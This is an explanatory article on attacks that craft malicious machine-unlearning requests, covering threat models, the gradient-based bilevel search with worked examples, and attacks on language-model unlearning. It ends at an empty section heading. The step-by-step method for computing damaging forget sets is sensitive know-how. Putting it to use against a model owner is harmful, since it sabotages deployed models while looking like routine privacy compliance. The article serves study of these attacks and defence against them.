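# White-box attacks on machine unlearning: forget sets built to damage the model

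## Machine unlearning and the deletion request

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training records from a trained machine-learning model. This is harder than deleting a record from a database, because what the model learned from each record is spread across millions of numerical parameters and mixed with what it learned from the others. An unlearning method tries to remove one record's contribution and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers developed these methods mostly to protect privacy, but they also create a vulnerability, because a deletion request lets someone outside the organisation cause a change to a working model. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, can try to compute a request that does as much damage as possible when the owner carries it out.

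### Parameters, loss and gradient

Training a model means searching for good values for its parameters, the numbers inside it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes this search for a neural network. The algorithm starts from random values, takes a record, and computes the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the record's correct label. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient gives these directions by listing how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly steps against the gradient, and a small constant called the learning rate sets the length of each step.

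A model with one parameter can illustrate what unlearning has to do. Suppose the training records are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the model is one number $\theta$, and the loss on a record $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2$. Training sets $\theta$ to the average, 5, where the gradients of the three losses sum to zero. Then someone asks the owner to delete the 9. Retraining on 2 and 4 would give $\theta = 3$, so a good unlearning method should move $\theta$ from 5 to near 3 without retraining.

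### Why people ask for deletion, and what retraining costs

The best-known law behind deletion requests is Article 17 of the European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. It obliges an organisation to erase a person's data without undue delay when one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these grounds. For instance, a person may ask for erasure because the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, because it processed the data unlawfully, or because the person has withdrawn consent and no other lawful basis remains. California and Canada have laws with similar provisions.

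How far this right extends to a trained model is less settled. The EDPB (2024), the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators, considers that a regulator who finds unlawful processing may order the developer to erase part of a dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem when weighing such an order. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the board commissioned without adopting its views, reads erasure as covering both the record and its influence on the model. Whether a person can insist on full retraining is disputed. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Models in the dark* that some legal scholars argue Article 17 supports the demand, since only retraining comes with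 a proven guarantee, while the French regulator CNIL accepts that an organisation may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much.

There are reasons besides privacy to unlearn data. Huang, Liu and colleagues note in *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) that large training sets often contain copyrighted material that nobody meant to include. In *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues also cite the removal of mislabelled, outdated or biased records.

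Retraining from scratch would satisfy nearly everyone if it were cheap. It is cheap for small models, and Shrishak recommends it for them. The owner of a large model must pay for the whole training run again, possibly many times, because requests keep arriving. Retraining also requires the original data. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, point out that privacy rules may forbid keeping that data indefinitely, so the law that creates deletion requests can also prevent retraining.

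### Exact and approximate unlearning

Huang and colleagues write unlearning as a function. A learning algorithm turns the training set $D_{\text{train}}$ into the target model $f_{\text{target}}$, the trained model that receives the request. The request names a forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, the records to unlearn. Everything else in the training data is the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, on which the model should go on working. The unlearning method $U$ then produces a new model:

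$$f_{\text{unlearn}} = U(f_{\text{target}},\, D_{\text{forget}},\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Some methods make no use of the retain set and need only the first two inputs.

Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as exact when training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set yields the same distribution of models as training without the forget set from the start. They compare distributions rather than individual models because training is random. The starting values and the order of the records differ from run to run, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters.

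Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to imitate the result of retraining without the deleted data, using less computation. Some approximate methods come with a certificate, a mathematical bound on the difference from retraining. In the version that Warnecke and colleagues use, the probability that the resulting model falls in any given set may differ between unlearning and retraining by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, plus a small constant $\delta$ in a looser variant. Most approximate methods for deep networks have no such bound, and their developers rely on experiments that are hard to interpret. Shrishak notes that two models can have similar parameters even when their training data do not overlap, so closeness to a retrained model does not prove that a record's influence is gone.

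### SISA: retraining a part

The standard exact method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training, from Bourtoule and colleagues, changes how the owner trains the model. The owner divides the training data at random into shards, trains a model on each in isolation, and combines their outputs by vote to make a prediction. When a deletion request arrives, the owner removes the record from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. Each shard is also divided into slices. The owner adds these to the training one at a time and saves the parameters before each addition, so retraining can restart from the parameters saved just before the record's slice was added. For a single request, $S$ shards cut the retraining work by a factor of about $S$, and $R$ slices cut it by up to a further factor of $(R+1)/2$.

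In practice the gains were smaller. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On the much harder ImageNet photographs, the speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36 times, and top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's top five predictions) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points. The speed-up also shrinks as requests accumulate. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that around 150 deletions are enough to affect all 20 shards, at which point the owner is retraining everything.

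*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves SISA's exactness against non-adaptive requesters, meaning those who do not choose their deletions in response to the models the owner has published. The proof does not cover an attacker who reads the parameters before choosing the forget set, though this does not mean that such a request does harm.

### Methods that edit the parameters

The approximate methods work directly on the target model. Gradient ascent, the simplest, runs training backwards on the forget set. It steps along the gradient instead of against it, so that the model's error on those records goes up:

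$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate, $L_{\text{forget}}$ for the loss on the forget set and $\nabla$ for its gradient. In the one-parameter model, the gradient of the loss on the 9 is $2(5-9) = -8$. With $\eta = 1/4$, one step takes $\theta$ from 5 to 3, the value retraining would give. A second step takes it to 0 and a third to −4.5. The rule has no built-in stopping point, since the loss on the deleted record keeps growing as $\theta$ moves further away, so the owner has to choose the step length and the number of steps carefully.

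Two variants add a term to hold the model in place. Both lower a combined objective:

- Gradient ascent with a retain-loss term minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$. The second part is the ordinary loss on the retain set, so the method pays a price for every new mistake there.
- Gradient ascent with a KL-divergence term minimises $-L_{\text{forget}} + \text{KL}_{\text{retain}}$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method compares the probabilities that the new model and the target model assign to each possible label on the retain set, which ties the new model to the old one's answers, right or wrong.

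Huang and colleagues tested all three on image classifiers, each time making one pass over the forget set in batches of up to 128 images. With plain gradient ascent, unlearning 100 images or fewer therefore takes a single step.

Warnecke and colleagues start from a more general request, in which the owner replaces a set of records $Z$ with corrected versions $\tilde Z$. Their first-order update moves the trained parameters $\theta^*$ by

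$$\Delta = -\tau \Big( \sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta^*) - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) \Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one record and $\tau$ is a small constant, the unlearning rate. The first sum teaches the model the corrected records and the second takes out the originals. If there are no corrected versions, the first sum vanishes, and what remains is one step of gradient ascent on the records in $Z$. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning Attacks*, study requests for correction as well as for deletion. A correction gives the requester more to work with, because the requester supplies the new version of the record.

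The second-order update puts the inverse of the Hessian matrix, $H^{-1}$, in the place of $\tau$. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss, so it records how the slope itself changes as the parameters move. For a plain deletion the update is

$$\Delta = H^{-1} \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

When training ends, the gradients of all the records sum to zero. Removing some records leaves a nonzero gradient, and this gradient and the curvature together give an estimate of the new minimum, so there is no step length to choose. In the one-parameter model, the three records give a Hessian of 6, and the update moves $\theta$ from 5 to $5 - 8/6$, or about 3.67. The update stops short of the new minimum at 3 because the Hessian still includes the deleted record's curvature.

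Forming and inverting the Hessian is slow for large models, taking time on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ for $p$ parameters and $n$ records. Storing it takes $p^2$ numbers. Warnecke and colleagues handled a linear model of about 2,000 parameters in under a second. For a text model with 3.3 million parameters, they had to approximate the inverse, which took less than 30 seconds but weakened the guarantee. Their certificate also requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The losses of deep neural networks are not strongly convex.

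Qian and colleagues also describe two methods that use information from the training run. Unrolling SGD (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm) takes the gradients of the forget set at the model's initial parameters and adds them back to the final ones. In amnesiac unlearning, the owner logs the parameter changes from every training batch that contains data someone might later withdraw. When a deletion request arrives, the owner undoes the changes from the batches that contained the requested data.

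### An ordinary request, and what it takes for granted

Huang and colleagues report what happens when nobody is attacking. Their target model is a ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, which the organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They drew forget sets at random from the training images, unlearned them, and measured the share of images the model then classified correctly:

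| Images unlearned | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.15 | 97.93 | 86.88 |
| 20 | 89.01 | 99.09 | 87.89 |
| 50 | 86.18 | 99.21 | 88.03 |
| 100 | 86.72 | 99.36 | 88.29 |

After a request to delete 100 images, the model still classifies more than 99% of the retain set correctly, along with about 88% of the test set, photographs it never trained on. Its accuracy on the forgotten images is about 87%, close to its test accuracy, which is roughly what retraining should give. This is partly due to tuning, since Huang and colleagues picked the learning rate to produce this pattern on honest requests. The smallest request lowers accuracy on the retain set the most, perhaps because the single step then depends on only ten images.

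All of these requests were for images that were in the training data, as the definitions assume. Bourtoule and colleagues define a user's data as a subset of the dataset, and Huang and colleagues observe that the usual formulation of unlearning requires $D_{\text{forget}} \subset D_{\text{train}}$, while hardly anyone asks what happens if this is false. A request to delete a record that was never in the data matters little for SISA, because the owner has to find the shard that holds the record and no shard does. Gradient ascent has no such step and computes a gradient for whatever record and label it receives. Suppose someone asks the owner of the one-parameter model to delete the number 100, which was never in the data. Retraining would leave $\theta$ at 5, but one step of gradient ascent, at the learning rate that worked well for the 9, moves it to −42.5.

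Huang and colleagues' attack exploits this gap. A model owner could try to close it by checking each deletion request against the training records, but an owner who chose an approximate method because the original data was gone may have nothing left to check against.

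## What a white-box attacker is assumed to know and control

A model owner who cannot check deletion requests is in danger only if someone can work out a harmful request. Research papers usually call that person a white-box attacker. Strictly, the term means only that the attacker has access to the model's internals. But each paper's threat model (its statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants) adds further assumptions, which differ between papers.

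### What the attacker needs

The one-parameter model shows what each piece of knowledge is for. Training on 2, 4 and 9 left $\theta$ at 5. If the owner unlearns a record $z$ with one step of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 1/4, the new value is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 5 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2(5 - z) = 5 + \frac{5 - z}{2}$$

To move $\theta$ to 0, an attacker solves this for $z$ and asks the owner to delete the number 15. The calculation uses the parameter, the unlearning method and the learning rate. If the owner had set the learning rate to 1/40, the same request would have moved $\theta$ only to 4.5. The attacker also needs some idea of the data the model has to fit to know that 0 is a bad value for $\theta$. The attack works only if the owner carries out the request.

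For a real model, this makes five separate assumptions:

- the architecture and parameters of the target model
- the unlearning method and its settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps
- some training records, as raw material for the forget set
- the retain set, or similar data that can stand in for it, to measure the damage
- the right to submit requests that the owner will act on.

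Two of the main threat models come from Huang and Qian and their co-authors, who attack image classifiers. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, attack classifiers of images and of tabular data such as survey answers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, study large reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, study requests to remove an entity, such as a person or a brand, from a language model. For each paper, the table combines the white-box attacker's stated knowledge with the algorithm's inputs.

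| Threat model | Parameters | Unlearning method | Training records | Retain set or stand-in | What the attacker submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Those in the request | Only to estimate the Hessian | Corrections to records |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | An accessible subset | Only to estimate the Hessian | Deletions of genuine records |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A subset | Yes | Deletions of altered images |
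| Chen and colleagues | Yes | The loss it uses | All | Not needed | Deletions of genuine or altered texts |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Names of entities |

Some of these assumptions appear only in the algorithms. Huang and colleagues assume the attacker has a subset of the training data, which they consider reasonable because the attacker may be a data owner who contributed to it. But their algorithm also takes the retain set as an input, because it searches for the request that raises the loss on that set. A sample of similar photographs would probably work instead, since the attacked models also failed on test images not used in the search. Chen and colleagues list the architecture and the training data as known to the attacker but not the parameters, which their attack needs to compute the gradients it compares.

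The attacker in Li and colleagues' paper needs the least. The paper finds that a language model can represent two entities along overlapping directions even when they are largely unrelated, so removing one also damages the other. The attacker runs entity names through the model, reads its internal activations, and picks names whose representations overlap with the target's. The attacker doesn't need gradients or knowledge of how the owner will unlearn.

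An attack also assumes how large an unlearning request the attacker can make. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) lists request size first among the limits on an attacker, followed by the fraction of the data the attacker may name, knowledge of the system and knowledge of the training set. The assumed size varies widely between papers. Huang and colleagues submit 10 to 100 images, at most 0.2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Qian and colleagues submit 2% to 10% of the training images, which would be 1,000 to 5,000 for the whole of CIFAR-10. Few individuals could claim that large a share of a training set, but a company that had licensed its archive to the model's owner might, as might a group of users acting together.

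### Altering records, choosing them and planting them

Two attackers with the same knowledge can differ greatly in what they may put in a request. In the one-parameter model, an attacker who can invent $z$ can set $\theta$ to any value, while for one limited to the genuine records 2, 4 and 9, every combination leaves $\theta$ between 3 and 7 after the single step.

An attacker who can alter records may submit versions that differ from the ones in the training data. Huang and colleagues' attacker changes the pixels of the images and keeps their labels. Chen and colleagues append a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) to each text in the forget set. Both attacks depend on the owner not comparing the request with the stored originals. The corrections that Qian and colleagues study are harder to catch with such a comparison. Their attacker names a real training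 image and, citing noise in the data or privacy, asks the owner to replace it with a "corrected" one, in which no pixel value has changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A membership check, which tests whether requested records were in the training data, would find the original and approve the request, since the corrected version is expected to be new.

Choosing means deciding which genuine records to delete. In Zhao and colleagues' main setting, the attacker has access to part of the training data and decides for each record whether to request its deletion. In Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker likewise chooses entity names from among the permitted requests. A membership check doesn't stop these attacks, because every record is real. Chen and colleagues tested both choosing and altering records on the same reasoning models and found that altering consistently did more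 harm, which they attribute to the attacker having fewer options when it can only choose. They call the choosing version an "exact unlearning attack", where "exact" means that the records are unaltered, though the owner in their experiments uses approximate unlearning methods such as gradient ascent.

Planting requires the attacker to get prepared records into the training data and later request their deletion. Zhao and colleagues explicitly rule this out by assuming the attacker cannot touch the training data before or during training.

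In Zhao and colleagues' second setting, requests reach the owner one after another, and the attacker tampers with other people's requests on the way. The attacker can add a small perturbation to a record that someone is adding or correcting, and can turn a deletion into a modification, so that the record stays in the data in altered form. They call this setting very restricted because the attacker owns no training data. But it also gives the attacker access that someone who only files requests lacks, because tampering with requests in transit requires a position inside the owner's systems or between the owner and its users.

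### What the attacker wants

Huang and colleagues mainly study a general attack, which aims to make the updated model do badly on everything outside the unlearning request. They also test a targeted version that makes the model do badly on one class of images and largely spares the others.

The other attacks on classifiers are mostly meant to cause specific errors that the attacker chooses. Qian and colleagues pick particular test photographs of birds and try to make the updated model label them as dogs. They give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that stops recognising stop signs. A wrong answer alone may not be enough when attacking a reasoning model, because a reader can notice that it does not match the written steps. Chen and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the answer is wrong and the reasoning coherently supports it. In a variant, the attacker leaves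 the answer correct and spoils the reasoning.

What the attacker needs to know depends partly on the goal. An attacker who wants the model to fail generally needs data that resemble the retain set, while one who wants a single photograph misclassified needs little more than that photograph.

An attacker may not need much optimisation to harm a group of people. Zhao and colleagues deleted randomly chosen records of white defendants, the smaller of the two racial groups they compared, from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. The gap between the groups widened, as measured by demographic parity, which compares how often the model gives each group a particular outcome, and equalized odds, which compares the model's error rates between the groups. Li and colleagues include demographic groups among their targets, and warn that a provider who faithfully carries out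 permitted requests could end up with a model that describes such a group inaccurately or offensively.

### Attacks that are easy to confuse with this one

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a trained model's input but not the model, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph so that the model misclassifies it. With an adversarial forget set, the attacker gets the owner to change the model so that it misclassifies unaltered photographs. Ordinary data poisoning also changes the model, but the attacker does it by corrupting the training data, and the harm is present when training ends.

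A much larger body of work tries to recover what a model was supposed to forget. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) recovered apparently forgotten information by rewording questions and using strategic prompts. Other attackers try to identify which records the owner deleted. Both kinds of attacker want to extract information from the model rather than damage it, and they need access at a different time. An attacker preparing a harmful unlearning request needs the model before the update, while one seeking deleted data needs the updated model and often the earlier one for comparison.

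"White-box" and "black-box" mean different things in research on privacy attacks and research on adversarial forget sets. In the privacy paper *WARP* (2025), even the black-box attacker knows the unlearning algorithm and settings such as the learning rate, and the white-box attacker also sees the parameters of the models before and after unlearning. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that the owner takes the old model offline immediately, so its white-box attacker has only the new one. The attacker in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) can query both models but cannot interfere with the unlearning process, whereas an adversarial forget set is designed to interfere with it.

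A cruder attack requires no knowledge of the model's parameters. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who poses as a normal user and sends a language model's owner a rapid burst of deletion requests, so that repeated updates degrade the model. The attacker only needs the owner to process every request.

### Who could have this access

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come closest to the white-box assumption, and Li and colleagues use them as their example of it. If the developer of such a model runs unlearning privately on its own copy, the attacker knows the architecture and also the parameters, unless the developer has trained the model further since publishing it. The attacker still has to guess the unlearning method and its settings.

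Guessing the owner's unlearning method well enough may not be very hard. Huang and colleagues prepared requests for one of their three gradient-ascent methods and had the owner use another. Accuracy on the retain set still fell by up to 91 to 94 percentage points, depending on the pair, compared with 93 to 95 when the attacker guessed correctly. But the three methods share the gradient-ascent term and ran at the same learning rate, so even a wrong guess was mostly right. Zhao and colleagues mixed less similar methods on a dataset of diabetes surveys. Requests prepared for a first-order, second-order or unrolling-SGD update succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts when the owner used one of the other two. This is better evidence, but it comes from a much simpler task.

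The attack would also damage only the copy the developer edits, which would affect the developer's own service or its next release. People who downloaded the earlier parameters would keep a working model.

An insider might satisfy all five assumptions. Jasiorski and colleagues compare an attacker who knows the parameters to someone with an administrator's access, but a real administrator who can overwrite the parameters can ruin the model without a forget set. The attack makes more sense for an employee who can read the model but not change it, or for someone who wants sabotage to look like routine compliance with privacy law. Someone who stole a copy of the parameters would be in much the same position as that employee.

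An attacker targeting a closed service does not have the parameters, so they have to prepare the request on a surrogate model or estimate the gradient from repeated queries. Estimating the gradient still assumes a lot of access. The black-box attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiments learns what the retain loss would be after the owner unlearned each candidate request, which a service that only returns predictions does not reveal.

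Chen and colleagues say they use the white-box setting to measure the greatest impact the attack could have, and that a realistic attacker would have only black-box access. Qian and colleagues make a similar distinction. Starting from the strong attacker makes sense because an owner cannot be sure what outsiders will learn, especially if it later publishes the parameters or someone leaks them. A defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance could then fail without warning. The owner also has white-box access to its own model, so it can run the attack as a test before it starts accepting requests. The test may still understate the danger, because the search finds a local optimum and a more damaging request may exist.

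The objection is that results obtained this way describe a situation that hardly ever arises. Jasiorski and colleagues doubt that the more sophisticated attacks would be easy to carry out, because of other people's requests rather than anything to do with the parameters. In the experiments, only the attacker makes requests, but a large system would receive ordinary requests at the same time, and these would change the model that the attacker had prepared for. The researchers think this could weaken or strengthen the attack, and leave the question to future research.

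A white-box experiment estimates how much harm a request can do, but it provides almost no evidence of how likely the request is. For an open-weight model, the parameters are the easiest to get of the five things the attacker is assumed to have. The right to submit requests is much harder to get, and the papers mostly assume the attacker has it. Li and colleagues, for instance, let their attacker pick from pools of 10,000 to 100,000 entities eligible for removal, but a person who invokes a right to erasure can normally request removal of only their own data.

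### Whether anyone accepts such requests

As of December 2026, no provider appears to accept forget sets from users and unlearn them from a deployed model. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI can instead opt out of having their conversations used for training, as James (2026) explains in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Opting out applies to future training. At OpenAI, it does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible for training, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC points out that deleting an account does not necessarily undo the training either.

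*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that some developers of AI music tools reassure musicians that their work can be removed after training. It quotes Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy, who warns that a contractual promise to leave a work out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten it. Castle is campaigning for musicians to insist on consent in advance, but the distinction is valid regardless of that campaign.

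A provider may also use "unlearning" to mean something else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers now apply the word to many techniques never meant to reproduce the result of retraining, including filters that block certain outputs without changing the parameters. A forget set cannot damage parameters that nobody updates, so a provider that relies on filters is safe from this attack, though it has not removed the data's influence.

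A provider that unlearned data on request would not necessarily give an attacker all the powers assumed in the experiments. In an ordinary erasure request, a person identifies themselves and the organisation looks up their data. If the provider unlearned its own copies, the requester could not alter them, but could still choose which records to withdraw or plant some in advance. Attacks that alter the records require a provider that accepts them from the requester, most plausibly because it no longer has the originals.

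Huang and colleagues judged in 2024 that the current risk was low because unlearning had not yet been widely deployed, and nothing about the services offered in 2026 contradicts this. But demand is growing. Yoon and colleagues write that providers increasingly face requests to remove the effect of particular training data. Attackers could also exploit unlearning in security software. In *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose fast unlearning for spam filters and intrusion detectors, which may have to forget a compromised sender or sensor at short notice. Some of the data these systems receive comes from the people they are meant to stop, and the researchers acknowledge that an adversary might have poisoned the training data or might make a lawful request for deletion.

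## How a harmful forget set is computed

To move the one-parameter model to 0, the attacker could solve an equation for the number to delete. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because it has millions of parameters, a request to delete ten CIFAR-10 photographs contains about 30,000 pixel values, and many sets of bad parameters would do, so the attacker has no particular one to solve for. Huang and colleagues instead search for a harmful request. The attacker runs the unlearning on a private copy of the model, measures the damage, works out how a change to each pixel would affect it, and adjusts the pixels.

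### One optimisation inside another

Write $X$ for the images in the forget set, whose labels stay as they are, $\theta$ for the target model's parameters, and $\theta'(X)$ for the parameters after the owner has unlearned $X$. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_X \; g(X) = L_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta'(X)\big), \qquad \theta'(X) = U(\theta, X)$$

where $g$ is the post-unlearning retain loss. Problems like this are called bilevel, because the outer optimisation depends on the result of an inner one. In the inner optimisation, the owner changes the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. In the outer one, the attacker changes the images to raise the loss on the retain set.

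*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general form in which the inner problem is solved to its optimum. Researchers usually approximate that optimum with a fixed number of gradient steps. An attacker who knows the unlearning method doesn't need this approximation, because the owner also takes a fixed number of steps and the attacker can copy them.

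This makes unlearning easier to simulate than training. An attacker who poisons training data solves a similar outer problem, but the inner problem is an entire training run. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) made the calculation practical by cutting the simulated training short. The model owner in Huang and colleagues' attack takes only one step, so the simulation doesn't need to be shortened.

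The attacker can also choose a different outer loss. Huang and colleagues compute this loss on images of a single class for their targeted attack. The attack in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) changes how certain the model is about its predictions without changing the predicted labels.

### The search, step by step

The white-box algorithm has six steps:

1. The attacker takes some genuine training records as the first version of $X$.
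2. The attacker unlearns $X$ on a copy of the target model, using the owner's method and settings.
3. The attacker measures the updated copy's loss on the retain set, which gives $g(X)$.
4. The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla g(X)$, which shows how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower that loss.
5. The attacker moves the images along this gradient: $X \leftarrow X + \eta_{\text{adv}} \nabla g(X)$.
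6. The attacker goes back to the second step with the altered images and a fresh copy of the target model, and stops after a set number of rounds.

The attacker chooses the attack step size $\eta_{\text{adv}}$ independently of the owner's learning rate $\eta$, and the owner sees only the final images.

The search uses the loss rather than accuracy because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every predicted label the same, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. The loss changes even when a prediction becomes only slightly less confident.

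### The gradient for a single unlearning step

The fourth step is the difficult one, because the pixels affect the retain loss only through the unlearning. With one step of gradient ascent, the new parameters are

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(X; \theta)$$

The target model's parameters $\theta$ do not depend on $X$, but the gradient does. Let $M$ be the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the forget loss,

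$$M = \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{forget}}(X;\theta)}{\partial \theta \, \partial X}$$

with one row for each parameter and one column for each pixel value. An entry shows how much the gradient for one parameter changes when one pixel changes. A small change $dX$ in the images therefore moves the new parameters by $\eta M \, dX$.

Now let $v = \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta')$ be the gradient of the retain loss at the new parameters. Moving the parameters by $\eta M\,dX$ changes the retain loss by $v^\top \eta M \, dX$, so

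$$\nabla g(X) = \eta \, M^\top v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction of parameter change that would most harm the model's performance on the retained data. Multiplying $v$ by $M^\top$ gives the pixel changes to the images that would turn the owner's ascent step further towards $v$.

The owner in Huang and colleagues' experiments also uses weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Neither changes $M$ when there is only one step, because the shrinkage doesn't depend on the images and there is no previous step to carry over. The retain-loss term in the second gradient-ascent method changes $\theta'$, and therefore $v$, but not $M$.

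The KL-divergence term should have even less effect. Before the first step, the new model and the target model are identical, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. In principle, a single step with this term is the same as a step of plain gradient ascent. This probably helps explain why requests prepared for one of the three methods worked so well against the others.

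### A worked example

Suppose a model with one parameter $w$ predicts $wx$ from an input $x$, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. It has learned $w = 1$ from records with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. One of these records stays in the retain set. The attacker takes another, changes its input to 1.1, and considers asking the owner to unlearn the altered record. The owner unlearns with one step of gradient ascent, using a step size of $\eta = 0.5$.

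The gradient of the forget loss with respect to $w$ is $(wx - y)x$, which is $0.1 \times 1.1 = 0.11$. Unlearning moves $w$ to $1 + 0.5 \times 0.11 = 1.055$, and the retain loss rises from zero to $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.055)^2$, or about 0.0015.

To improve the request, the attacker needs two quantities. The gradient of the retain loss at the new parameter is $v = 1.055 - 1 = 0.055$. The mixed derivative at the old parameter, $w = 1$, is $M = 2wx - y = 1.2$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is therefore $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.055 = 0.033$, and an attack step of size 5 moves the input from 1.1 to 1.265. Unlearning the altered record moves $w$ to about 1.168 and raises the retain loss to 0.014, more than nine times the loss from unlearning the unaltered record. The table adds a second attack step.

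| Attack steps taken | Input to unlearn | $w$ after unlearning | Retain loss | Gradient in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 1.055 | 0.0015 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 1.265 | 1.168 | 0.014 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 1.906 | 1.864 | 0.373 | 1.214 |

The damage accelerates as the input moves away from 1 because both factors in the gradient grow. The new parameter fits the retained record less well, which increases $v$, and the forget gradient becomes more sensitive to the input, which increases $M$.

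An attacker who starts from the genuine record, $x = 1$, has no gradient to follow. The model fits that record perfectly, so its forget gradient is zero and unlearning leaves $w$ at 1. The retained record still fits too, so $v = 0$ and the gradient in $x$ is $0.5 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$, even though the mixed derivative is not zero. A small random change to the input is enough to make the gradient nonzero. An image classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss never reaches a loss of exactly zero, so a search that starts from its genuine records generally has a small gradient to follow.

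The result depends on the direction of that first change. If the attacker starts from 0.9 instead of 1.1, each step lowers the input, and the search settles at 0.5, where $M = 0$ and the retain loss is only 0.0078. This is a local optimum because small changes in either direction reduce the damage, although inputs well above 1 would cause far more. The algorithm cannot detect this, so an attacker has reason to try several starting sets and step sizes.

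### Why the computer never stores the matrix

For a real model such as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, $M$ would have more than 300 billion entries for ten CIFAR-10 images and take up over a terabyte. But the attacker needs only the product $M^\top v$, which has one entry per pixel value.

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in machine learning, can find this product directly. It records the operations in a calculation and then works backwards through them, applying the chain rule to each. The attacker first computes $v$ and treats it as a constant. Multiplying it by the forget gradient gives a single number:

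$$s(X) = v^\top \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(X;\theta)$$

The gradient of $s$ with respect to $X$ is exactly $M^\top v$, and one more backward pass computes it. In the worked example, $s = 0.055\,(x-1)x$, and its derivative at $x = 1.1$ is $0.055 \times 1.2 = 0.066$. Multiplying by $\eta$ gives 0.033 again.

The same method computes the product of a Hessian and a vector without computing the Hessian itself. In a comparison on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, one such product took two to three times as long as an ordinary gradient on three kinds of network with the JAX software library. With PyTorch, another library, this rose to four to five times as long on two of the three. The attack's mixed products should take about as long as Hessian-vector products, since they differ only in that the last pass differentiates with respect to pixels.

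The attacker can write the unlearning step as ordinary code and have the software differentiate the whole calculation. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) explains that a backward pass can't get through a standard optimiser's update, because the optimiser overwrites the old parameters to save memory and doesn't record the step. The paper's PyTorch library, higher, replaces the optimiser with a version that keeps both sets of parameters and records the step between them. Huang and colleagues use this library for their attack.

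### Unlearning in several steps

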